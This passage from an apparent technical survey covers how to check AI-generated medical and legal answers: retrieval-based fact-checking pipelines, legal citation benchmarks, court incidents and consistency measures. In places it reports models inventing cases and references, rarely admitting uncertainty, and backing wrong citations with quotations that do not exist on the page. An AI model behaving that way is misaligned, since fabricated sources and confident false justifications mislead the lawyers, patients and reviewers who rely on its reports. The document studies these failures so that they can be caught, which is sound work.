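| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
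| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers refined their prompts on that set. On the other three sets, the system accepted about half of the false facts but almost never rejected a true one. On every set, more answers improved than got worse. The largest gain, on the tumour board cases, has the weakest support because one researcher assessed those answers, supervised by the doctor who had written the prompts. For the 60 questions on prostate and breast cancer, four doctors rated the answers independently.

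Adding worked examples to the prompts made the checker stricter. Going from no examples to four raised the share of false facts it caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of its objections that were correct from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues chose four because the rewriting step can leave a wrongly rejected fact intact. That worked on the tuning set, but on the tumour board cases rewriting made 17% of the wrongly rejected facts false.

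Ordinary self-criticism sometimes worked better than checking against documents. The researchers compared their system with Self-Refine, a self-criticism method, on AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with 1,337 scoring criteria. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with Self-Refine. The score of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, rose from 20.2 to 24.6 with fact-checking and to 21.0 with Self-Refine. The two methods did about equally well with three Gemini models.

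AMEGA's scoring may partly explain GPT-4o's result, since an answer can lose points for leaving something out. Self-criticism can prompt the model to add what is missing, but fact-checking corrects only statements already in the draft, so a pipeline that checks claims also needs a way to find omissions.

### Self-MedRAG and its predecessors

Methods that give a model outside information for checking its answers became popular in 2023. In CRITIC, a model tests its draft with tools such as a search engine and then revises it. In Self-RAG, a model learns to write special markers as it answers, recording whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the answer. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models* that Self-RAG's judgments generalized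 poorly to medicine. They trained a medical version, Self-BioRAG, on about 84,000 biomedical examples. On three sets of medical exam questions, it scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the best open model with up to 7 billion parameters.

Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, used ready-made models instead of training a new one. Their system begins with two searches. One, called BM25, looks for the same words as the question, which suits drug names. The other, Contriever, looks for a similar meaning, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". The system merges the two ranked lists by giving each passage a score:

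> score = 1 / (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second list)

A passage ranked third on both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317. One ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307, so the passage ranked fairly high on both lists scores higher.

A DeepSeek model then writes an answer and a rationale, a series of statements explaining the answer. A small entailment model compares each statement with every passage. A statement counts as supported if the model's confidence that a passage entails it is above 0.5 for at least one passage. The system releases the answer if at least 70% of the statements are supported. Otherwise, it adds the unsupported statements to the search query and starts another round.

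Suppose a rationale has five statements, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.20. Only three of the five (60%) have support, so the system searches again. If new passages raise the fourth statement to 0.75, support reaches 80% and the system gives its answer, even though the fifth statement, which could be the one about the dose, still has no support. A medical pipeline could require support for every statement about treatment, whatever the overall percentage.

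Ryan and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from MedQA and PubMedQA, leaving out PubMedQA questions with the answer "maybe".

| Set-up | PubMedQA accuracy | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) only | 66.8% | 41.7% |
| Meaning search (Contriever) only | 67.9% | 43.3% |
| Both searches, merged | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Merged searches and checking loop, small entailment model | 79.8% | 83.3% |
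| Merged searches and checking loop, Llama 3.1-8B | 78.8% | 82.9% |

The checking loop added 10.7 points on PubMedQA and 3.3 on MedQA. The choice of checker made little difference, so using the entailment model, which is far smaller than Llama, would save compute.

Better evidence probably doesn't explain the jump from 43% to 80% on MedQA, because the merged list contains passages from the same two searches. GPT-4o scored 88% on MedQA without documents in tests by Zhan and colleagues. A fault in the set-up or distracting passages may have lowered the single-search scores. The comparison also lacks a run without documents, so it can't show whether searching helped.

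Most of the gain came in the second round. A third round did not improve accuracy on PubMedQA and slightly lowered it on MedQA. How much each round added is uncertain, because the round-by-round accuracies peak at 83.3% on PubMedQA and 86.1% on MedQA, both higher than the final results in the table.

Adding unsupported statements to the query is also risky because, if a statement is false, the system searches for evidence to support it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem when a model's initial reasoning guided the search. In one child's case, the model suspected parvovirus, so the search concentrated on parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A query such as "causes of fever and rash in children" would be more neutral.

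### Checking against curated databases

Expert-maintained databases avoid some of the problems of searching text, because a program can look up an exact name. GeneAgent (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to explain what a group of genes does together. GPT-4 proposes a biological process and writes an analysis. It then breaks these into claims, uses the gene names to query 18 biomedical databases, and checks each claim against the results itself.

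The system produced 15,903 claims about 1,106 groups of genes and could look up 99.6% of them. It judged 84% of those supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted. It gave no clear verdict on the remaining 7%, which is more than 1,000 claims, so a pipeline needs a rule for handling unclear verdicts as well as refuted claims.

Annotators reviewed 132 of the verdicts and found 122 (92%) correct. They judged whether each verdict matched the evidence GeneAgent had found, not whether the claim was true, so a correct reading of the wrong database could still count as a correct verdict. The 132 claims came from only ten groups of genes.

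The final answers improved less than one might expect from the 92%. On the largest set, the average similarity between the proposed process and the true one rose from 0.689 with GPT-4 alone to 0.705 with GeneAgent. Wang and colleagues found that, in the poor results they examined, the system had either rejected a correct name because the databases covered too little or approved a wrong one because it consulted an unsuitable database.

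This kind of lookup suits drug doses and interactions better than most medical advice, because drug names are standardised and references list doses and interactions separately. The gene results don't show how well it would work for either.

### Turning known failures into questions

A checker can save effort by focusing on the mistakes a system tends to make. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, applied this idea to research agents, which answer a question by searching and reading the web over dozens of steps. They had an agent attempt 90 tasks, and it got about half of them wrong. They compared the failed attempts with human solutions and sorted the 555 errors they found into 13 types. The most common errors were in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. Errors of reasoning, such as premature conclusions,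 came next.

The checker, DeepVerifier, uses the list of error types to decide what to look up. Suppose an agent has to find a researcher's earliest publication and takes the answer from a short online biography. DeepVerifier first summarises the agent's steps, noting the source and information from each. It then matches suspicious steps to error types, and in this case would flag the reliance on a secondary source. Next it writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source, such as "Does the researcher's own publication list include an earlier paper?" A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. Scores of 1 or 2 count as a rejection.

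The researchers tested DeepVerifier on 90 answers to questions that required web browsing, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Version | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 12 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 76% |
| No targeted questions, but free to search | 22 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 67% |
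| No searching | 36 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 57% |

Before checking, 53% of the answers were right, so the verifier gain was about 23 points for the full system, 14 without the targeted questions and 4 without searching. Without targeted questions, an agent tended to solve the whole task again and repeat its mistakes. The small checkers of medical images had a similar problem when they answered the original question again.

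Wan and colleagues then used the checker's feedback to guide new attempts. Across all 165 questions, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds, then fell to 59% by the tenth. The rate at which wrong answers were fixed dropped quickly, while the checker kept rejecting some right answers. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by at most about 3 points.

The same approach could work for medical answers if a builder had a list of past errors. For example, if a model often gives adult doses for children, the checker could require the patient's age and the age group in the dosing guide.

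### When the evidence is missing

The most basic failure is that the collection lacks the evidence or the search misses it. Kim and colleagues had medical experts assess the top 16 passages that a common medical search tool found for each of 200 questions. Of these passages, 21.8% contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

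When evidence is missing, a checker usually gives a verdict of neutral or "no evidence", which may reflect the search more than the claim. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check claims against 30 million medical passages. The model found no evidence for 26% of the claims with the search tool that Kim and colleagues used, but for only 8% with a newer one.

Treating such claims as false catches more errors but also rejects more true statements. Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy, in which clinicians had marked the errors. The percentages for the better search tool fit a total of 86 errors:

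| Verdicts treated as errors | Errors caught | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 22 of 86 (26%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Refuted or no evidence | 36 of 86 (42%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Refuted, no evidence or conflicting evidence | 48 of 86 (56%) | 48 of 102 (47%) |

Even the strictest rule missed 38 of the 86 errors. GPT-5.4 caught the same share of errors at its highest reasoning effort as at its lowest, though it used eight times as many reasoning tokens (the word pieces a model processes). Replacing the medical collection with Google searches cut the share caught from 26% to 17% or less.

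The same checker and search tool caught 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research papers. Claims like these are easier to check because their writers had particular evidence in mind. A builder who tested a checker only on SciFact could badly overestimate how well it would do on real answers.

### When the source doesn't support the claim

A draft can cite a real document on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. In one case from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body processes the drug. The study used 400 mg but didn't examine whether that dose was safe. Because the link works and the number matches, a reader has to compare the claim with the passage to notice the error.

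In Kim and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar problem with Search-R1, a model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. GPT-5.5 judged that 25.2% of Search-R1's claims had either no citation or only citations to passages that didn't support them.

Models also cite sources that may not exist. About 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, came from outside the search results. In a sample of these outside references, the researchers could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. Checking that a reference exists is therefore a useful first test, and it needs no language model. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends also asking whether the source supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's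 situation.

The passages can also make the draft worse. When GPT-4o drafted answers with retrieved passages, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of published clinical cases fell 5 points below its score without documents. Filtering out irrelevant passages and improving the search query reduced that drop to 1 point. A strong model could instead write the draft from memory and use documents only to check it, though Kim and colleagues did not test this design.

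### When the passage is true but misleading

A passage can support a claim that is wrong for a particular patient. "Adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen" is well supported in general, but it is bad advice for a woman in late pregnancy. The checker still returns "supported" with a real quotation from a good source, so its output gives no sign of the error.

Iqbal and colleagues labelled each of their 2,524 snippets twice, once as a general statement and once for the person in the question. The labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%), mostly in answers about detailed patient cases. Annotators also agreed less often on the patient-specific labels than on the general ones, so this is a hard judgment for people too. A pipeline can check for such differences by identifying which patients the passage covers and whether this patient is one of them. This check requires the full patient notes, which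 a checker given only isolated claims doesn't have.

Sometimes the source itself is wrong. Huang and colleagues found false content even on respected medical websites, including that of UCLA Health, a large American hospital system. A checker that relies on such content will also mark a false claim "supported." It can discover the error only by finding a conflicting source, which is one reason to keep searching after the first supporting passage.

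Several sources that agree may not be independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* warns that models give too much credit to evidence from a single trial. If three papers report on the same 200 patients, they provide much less evidence than three separate trials would. Outdated sources can also mislead the checker, but Huang and colleagues could not measure how often this happened because the passages in the main collection they used had no publication dates. A builder should store each document's date and remove guidelines when new ones replace them.

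### Extra calls and delay

Vladika and colleagues report that checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. Suppose an answer has seven facts, one of them false, and the system checks each fact in a separate call. It needs one call to write the draft, one to split it into facts, seven to check them, one to rewrite the false fact, one to check it again and one to rewrite the answer. That makes 12 calls, plus a new search for each of the eight checks.

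The delay doesn't have to grow as much as the cost. The system can check all seven facts at the same time, so the user waits for about six steps in a row instead of twelve. If every fact passes, the user waits for three. Each further round of correction adds at least two steps.

Larger claims require fewer checks, but whether they save money depends on which model splits the answer into claims. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests, when GPT-5.4 grouped the facts into larger claims, the whole process cost 19% more than checking atomic facts, despite needing far fewer checks. When the small open model gpt-oss-20B grouped them, it cost 34% less. An expensive model is therefore more useful for checking claims than for splitting the answer.

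DeepVerifier saves money by asking at most three questions per answer and stopping as soon as it accepts an answer. A medical pipeline could save money by checking every dose, contraindication and drug interaction but skipping background statements such as "ibuprofen is a painkiller". Errors in the skipped statements would then go undetected.

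## Checking legal answers and their citations

Legal writing makes part of this checking easier. Lawyers normally cite the court decision behind a rule they state, often down to the page, so confirming that the case exists can mostly be automated with a database lookup. Judging whether the case supports the lawyer's claim is much harder, and even strong models often get it wrong.

### Five checks on one citation

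Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives an example from a real court filing, which cited the case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* with this reference:

> 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The opinion starts on page 309 of volume 217 of *Federal Rules Decisions*, a published series, and the filing cited page 322. "S.D.N.Y." is the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. The filing attributed to the opinion a quotation about lawyers' duty to "take affirmative steps to monitor compliance".

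| What to establish | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Search for its name in a database | It exists |
| The reference and page are right | Look up the volume and first page, and compare the name, court and year | The reference leads to this case, and page 322 is part of it |
| The quotation is exact | Search the opinion for the quoted words | The words are not there |
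| The case supports the claim | Read the cited page and enough of the rest to understand it | It doesn't, because the opinion is mainly about who pays for recovering old emails |
| The case is still good law | Look for later decisions or rule changes that undo it | This needs a separate search, since the federal rules on electronic documents changed in 2006 and 2015 |

The false quotation is close to the content of a real 2004 opinion in the same lawsuit, which discusses lawyers' duty to monitor compliance. A model with only general information about the lawsuit could therefore easily rate the citation as plausible.

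### Models still invent cases

Without a database, models are very bad at recalling legal citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models for the cases that a court had relied on, and none scored above 7 out of 100. The test is harsh because it gives no credit for a suitable case that the court didn't cite. But the models seldom admitted that they didn't know the answer. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced this but did not make their citations more accurate.

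The same models scored between 40 and 96 at checking citations. These scores may overstate their ability. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 at judging whether a cited case was the right one, although it could recall almost no citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at recall, scored 70.4. The small model may have scored well for a reason such as that it tended to reject most citations.

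In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users. They checked more than 8,000 case citations using Westlaw, a subscription service, and CourtListener, a free nonprofit collection. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a different case.

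The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, at which rate a document with 20 citations would contain between one and two invented ones on average. Newer models also tended to cite more cases per document and to choose less famous cases, which take longer to check. The data end in late 2025, so they can't show how current models behave, but they give little reason to expect the problem to steadily disappear. Liu and colleagues also found more than 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations.

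### Finding planted errors

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts to test automatic checkers. They took 1,000 from briefs filed in federal appeals courts before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI-written text, and planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 were models' statements of what a case had decided, and only 42 of those were right.

The main checker was an agent that listed every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marked each as correct, false or pending. At each step it took one action, such as looking up a reference, opening an opinion, searching the opinion's text or searching the web, then updated the list. It had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The simpler checkers used the same models without tools or a running list. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the model Opus 4.8.

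The checkers were compared by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a checker's objections that are right) and recall (the share of errors it catches).

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
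| GPT-5, agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Tools helped every model catch more errors, but Gemini raised so many false alarms that its F1 score fell. Claude Code had the highest F1 score. For every 100 errors, it would catch about 63 and raise about 20 false objections, while the GPT-5 agent would catch about 84 and raise roughly 120. A law firm that has time to check the extra objections might reasonably prefer GPT-5, despite its lower F1 score. Precision would also fall for both agents in a brief with fewer errors than these excerpts.

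How much the agents caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error | Planted example | Caught by GPT-5 agent | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A reference to a series that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | "exclusions" instead of "carve-outs" | 95% | 72% |
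| Misstated content | A ruling reworded so that its meaning changes | 83% | 66% |

In the paper's results, five of the six agents did worst on wrong pages, although its conclusion calls misstated content the hardest type for all systems. Misstated content is still the more serious problem, because a wrong page number may only send the reader to the wrong part of the right case. The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate the agents' ability, since the planted citations used made-up series, while a model usually invents a citation to a real series.

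Long documents would also be difficult to check. The GPT-5 agent reached its step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same lookup, even though a typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### What public collections leave out

A database search can confirm that a case exists but not that it is invented. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A program that treated every missing case as invented would reject about one real citation in ten.

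The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, called 65.9% of them false. GPT-5 called 25.0% false and confirmed others through web searches or through opinions that cited the same case. A pipeline should report citations missing from CourtListener as "not found" and send them to be checked by a person or against a subscription database.

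Page numbers are also hard to check with free sources. About 20% of the opinions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, partly because the official page numbers come from commercial publishers. This probably explains many of the wrong page numbers. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so the gap is avoidable.

CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. None of the five error types covers this either, so a system could score perfectly on the benchmark without checking it. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a system that attempts this check for Indian law. Its database links each judgment to the cases and statutes it relies on. Before releasing an answer, the system checks whether a later judgment overruled a cited case, whether a cited statute is still in force and whether the cited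 cases conflict. If two revisions fail, it withholds the answer. Bose tested it on only 51 Supreme Court judgments, and some queries timed out. A "valid" result means only that the system found no problem in its own database, so a case would still pass if the judgment overruling it were missing from that database.

### The right case but the wrong page

Models also misjudge pages they are given, so better databases would not solve the whole problem. Verma gave 14 model set-ups a paragraph from a legal document and the text of the source it cited, and asked whether the source supported the claim. If the citation named a page, the models saw only that page. Some citations were genuine, and Verma had altered others in one of three ways.

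| Altered citation | Caught in court opinions | Caught in legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| The right case but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models mostly seem to have checked whether the cited page was on the right topic. Another page of the same opinion usually concerns the same dispute, so it passes that check even when it is unrelated to the claim. Three legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, and the true catch rates could be somewhat higher.

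When a model missed an error, its explanation could make matters worse by giving a lawyer who read only the explanation no reason to doubt it. In one example, a passage quoted a securities case on the need to read statements in context, but the altered page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported this with a quotation that does not appear on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 described the page as explicitly supporting the point.

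Many of these errors can be caught without a language model. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page as the source of a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would catch this if it allowed for brackets, omissions and differences in punctuation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent caught 95% of the altered quotations, perhaps because it could search within an opinion.

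Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words, to judge only the page they had, and not to accept a page just because it covered the same topic. On court opinions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also rejected more genuine citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to reject any page, but no better at telling wrong pages from right ones. That seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while the share of genuine citations it rejected rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

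More reasoning also helped, but false alarms are still a problem because most citations are right. Suppose a court opinion has 100 page citations and five are wrong. At its rates with high reasoning effort and the original prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch three of the five wrong citations and wrongly object to about 12 of the 95 correct ones.

### Auditing each claim as part of the answer

A system can also give the reader a verdict on each claim along with the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, built one that works as follows:

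1. A search program finds eight passages for the question.
2. A model called the Drafter writes the answer in five parts: conclusion, rule, explanation, application to the facts, and the conclusion again. It marks which passage supports each claim.
3. A simple program checks the format and the citation markers.
4. The same model acts as the Critic in a new conversation, where it sees the question, the passages and the draft but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.
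5. If the format check passes, the system releases the answer with the Critic's labels. If not, the Drafter tries again, for up to three rounds, after which the system marks the answer as failed.

The Critic can label a claim unsupported without blocking the answer. In 98.6% of runs, the first draft passed the format check and the system returned it unchanged.

Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. They counted an answer as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and every citation matched one of the eight passages. GANDR answered 131 questions correctly (70.8%), while the best competitor, a single prompt with the same five-part format, answered 110 (59.5%). Two systems that split the work among several steps or agents reached the right conclusion more than half the time but scored only 21.6%, because their citations were often missing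 or didn't match a passage.

The audit can't explain GANDR's lead because it didn't change the released answers. Qian and colleagues credit the Drafter's setup and the rule for releasing answers. The competing prompt told the model to check its own work against a list of criteria, and GANDR's drafting prompt left this out, so part of the gain may come from removing a self-check. When the researchers instead held back any draft in which fewer than 95% of the claims passed the audit, the system rewrote almost every answer and strict accuracy fell to 48.1%. GANDR's lead over the best competitor was smaller with three other models, at between 3.2 and 6.5 points.

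The audit, unlike the strict measure, tests whether a passage supports a claim. To validate it, two project collaborators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's labels. They agreed on 131, which Qian and colleagues used as the standard. The audit caught 88% of the claims that the annotators thought were not fully supported, and 80% of its objections were right, for an F1 score of 0.84. It was much worse at naming the problem, matching the annotators' exact label only 45.8% of the time.

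These figures probably overstate how well the audit works in ordinary use. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims from each of the Critic's four labels, so the Critic had objected to about three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that the annotators questioned 11 of the 35 claims it had labeled supported, or nearly a third. If the Critic labeled 80 of every 100 claims supported in practice, then at the same rates it would miss about 25 doubtful claims and catch about 16. A lawyer can use its objections to decide what to read first, but a "supported" label doesn't justify skipping the source.

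The test also made finding the law easier than it is in practice, because Qian and colleagues built the search collection from texts that came with the questions. The results show that GANDR can cite supplied material properly, but not that it can find the right cases in a full legal database.

A correct answer with real citations can still rest on bad legal reasoning. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 legal agent set-ups on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law and used a language model to check each agent's work for 27 types of error. The best set-up made at least one error in 89% of its runs. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct answers came with at least one error in stating or applying the law, such as a misstated rule or an ignored exception. These rates are probably higher than for everyday questions, because the researchers kept only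 fixed-answer questions that six other models had failed on every attempt. A builder who scores only final answers would still miss most of these errors.

### Tests of commercial research tools

Lawyers often use commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. Qian and colleagues cite an audit by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, in which such tools still gave false or unsupported answers to at least 17% of queries.

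A later report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), compares three other legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Each answered about 200 questions on US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. On a combined score, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. All but one participant did much worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction's law. The grade for sources combined relevance, validity and strength, so it doesn't show how often a cited case was real but didn't support the claim.

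The results may also favour the industry, because Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A law firm using one of the missing products would need to run its own test.

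### When a checking step fails in court

The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had used the simplest form of self-verification: he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. Looking the case up in a legal database would have exposed the error.

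A firm can have a proper checking process and still file false citations. In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with AI errors, including inaccurate citations and a misquotation of the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and that the training repeatedly warned about invented cases. The lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies, and a second review also missed the false citations (Insurance Journal, 2026). The opposing law firm found the errors.

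Opponents don't always notice invented citations, though. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case that Verma describes, the other side did not alert the court to them and seems to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter. The court refused to make the lawyer at fault pay the other side.

A pipeline can look up every reference and search for every quotation before it releases a document, which makes these simple checks harder to skip. It should check statutes as well as cases, since the Sullivan & Cromwell motion misquoted a statute and the citation tests by Liu and colleagues and by Verma covered only case law. A lawyer still has to read the cited pages, starting with those cited for the claims that matter most to the argument.

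## Measuring consistency across runs, wordings and models

When no document settles a question, a pipeline can still run it several times and compare the answers. Repeating the question with the same model shows how much the answer depends on chance, because models normally generate text partly at random. Rewording the question shows how much the answer depends on phrasing that shouldn't matter. Using other models shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model, which is useful to know because vendors regularly replace their models.

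### Agreement share and entropy

The agreement share is the share of answers that match the most common one. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. To calculate it, take the share p of each different answer, multiply it by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

> entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a patient has a mechanical heart valve, and a builder asks a model ten times which blood thinner to use.

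| Ten answers | Agreement share | Entropy | Chance that two random draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 warfarin | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 8 warfarin, 2 apixaban | 80% | 0.50 | 32% |
| 8 warfarin, 1 apixaban, 1 aspirin | 80% | 0.64 | 34% |
| 5 warfarin, 5 apixaban | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

In the second row, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. The third row has the same agreement share but a higher entropy because the two minority answers differ from each other. Entropy can reach 1.39 on a question with four options but only 0.69 on a yes-or-no question, so comparisons are safest between questions with the same number of options.

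None of these measures depends on whether the answer is correct. If the model had answered "apixaban", which is unsuitable for this patient, all ten times, it would have the same perfect scores as in the first row. This can happen because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it.

Written answers are harder to compare because the same advice can be worded differently. A program can score how similar two texts are, but *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that two very similar responses can omit the same information. For example, ten answers that all fail to mention a drug interaction would look consistent. It is safer to extract the decision from each answer, such as the drug and the dose, and compare the decisions.

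### Asking the same question again

Self-consistency, the majority vote over several answers from one model, works when the model's errors are scattered and its right answers coincide.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions of two kinds. On 80% of them, it knows the subject fairly well and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. On the other 20%, it has a false belief and each answer has only a 20% chance of being right. Overall, a single answer is right 68% of the time. A majority vote over five answers raises accuracy to 94% on the familiar questions but lowers it to 6% on the others, for an overall accuracy of about 77%. The vote helps on average, but it makes the false beliefs harder to notice because a majority of the answers now supports nearly every one of them.

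Self-consistency often improves accuracy only modestly. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 48 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B. Self-consistency raised the model's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.6% on school maths, from 31.0% to 37.8% on harder maths problems, and from 58.9% to 60.8% on school science questions.

Agreement can also indicate which answers to trust. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* with 16 models and six sets of questions. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Agreement between repeated runs scored 0.86 on simple maths problems, 0.64 on everyday knowledge and 0.58 on high-school statistics, where it was barely better than guessing.

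Agreement between runs can help separate right answers from wrong ones and still greatly overstate the chance that an answer is right. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.79, but the agreement score differed from the actual share of right answers by 39 percentage points on average. A builder therefore can't treat 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right without first checking it against questions with known answers. At temperature zero, repeated runs nearly always agree, so their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right.

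### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a question affects the answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question several times, changing the sentence structure or tone. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, then any that either of two automatic checks flagged as changing the meaning. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set. The researchers turned off random sampling, so differences between answers should come from the wording.

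Thirteen models answered different wordings of questions from two factual sets and two maths sets. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over all the wordings. Yet the majority result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, and at least two wordings led to different results for 29.7%. The average score barely changed because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

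Some of these changes on factual questions are less serious than they seem. Faghih and colleagues sorted each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, so a model counts as inconsistent if it answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another. Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but was right on only about 1% of the questions, so nearly all of its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Such changes still matter for a medical assistant, because the wording of a question would determine whether the patient gets false advice or none.

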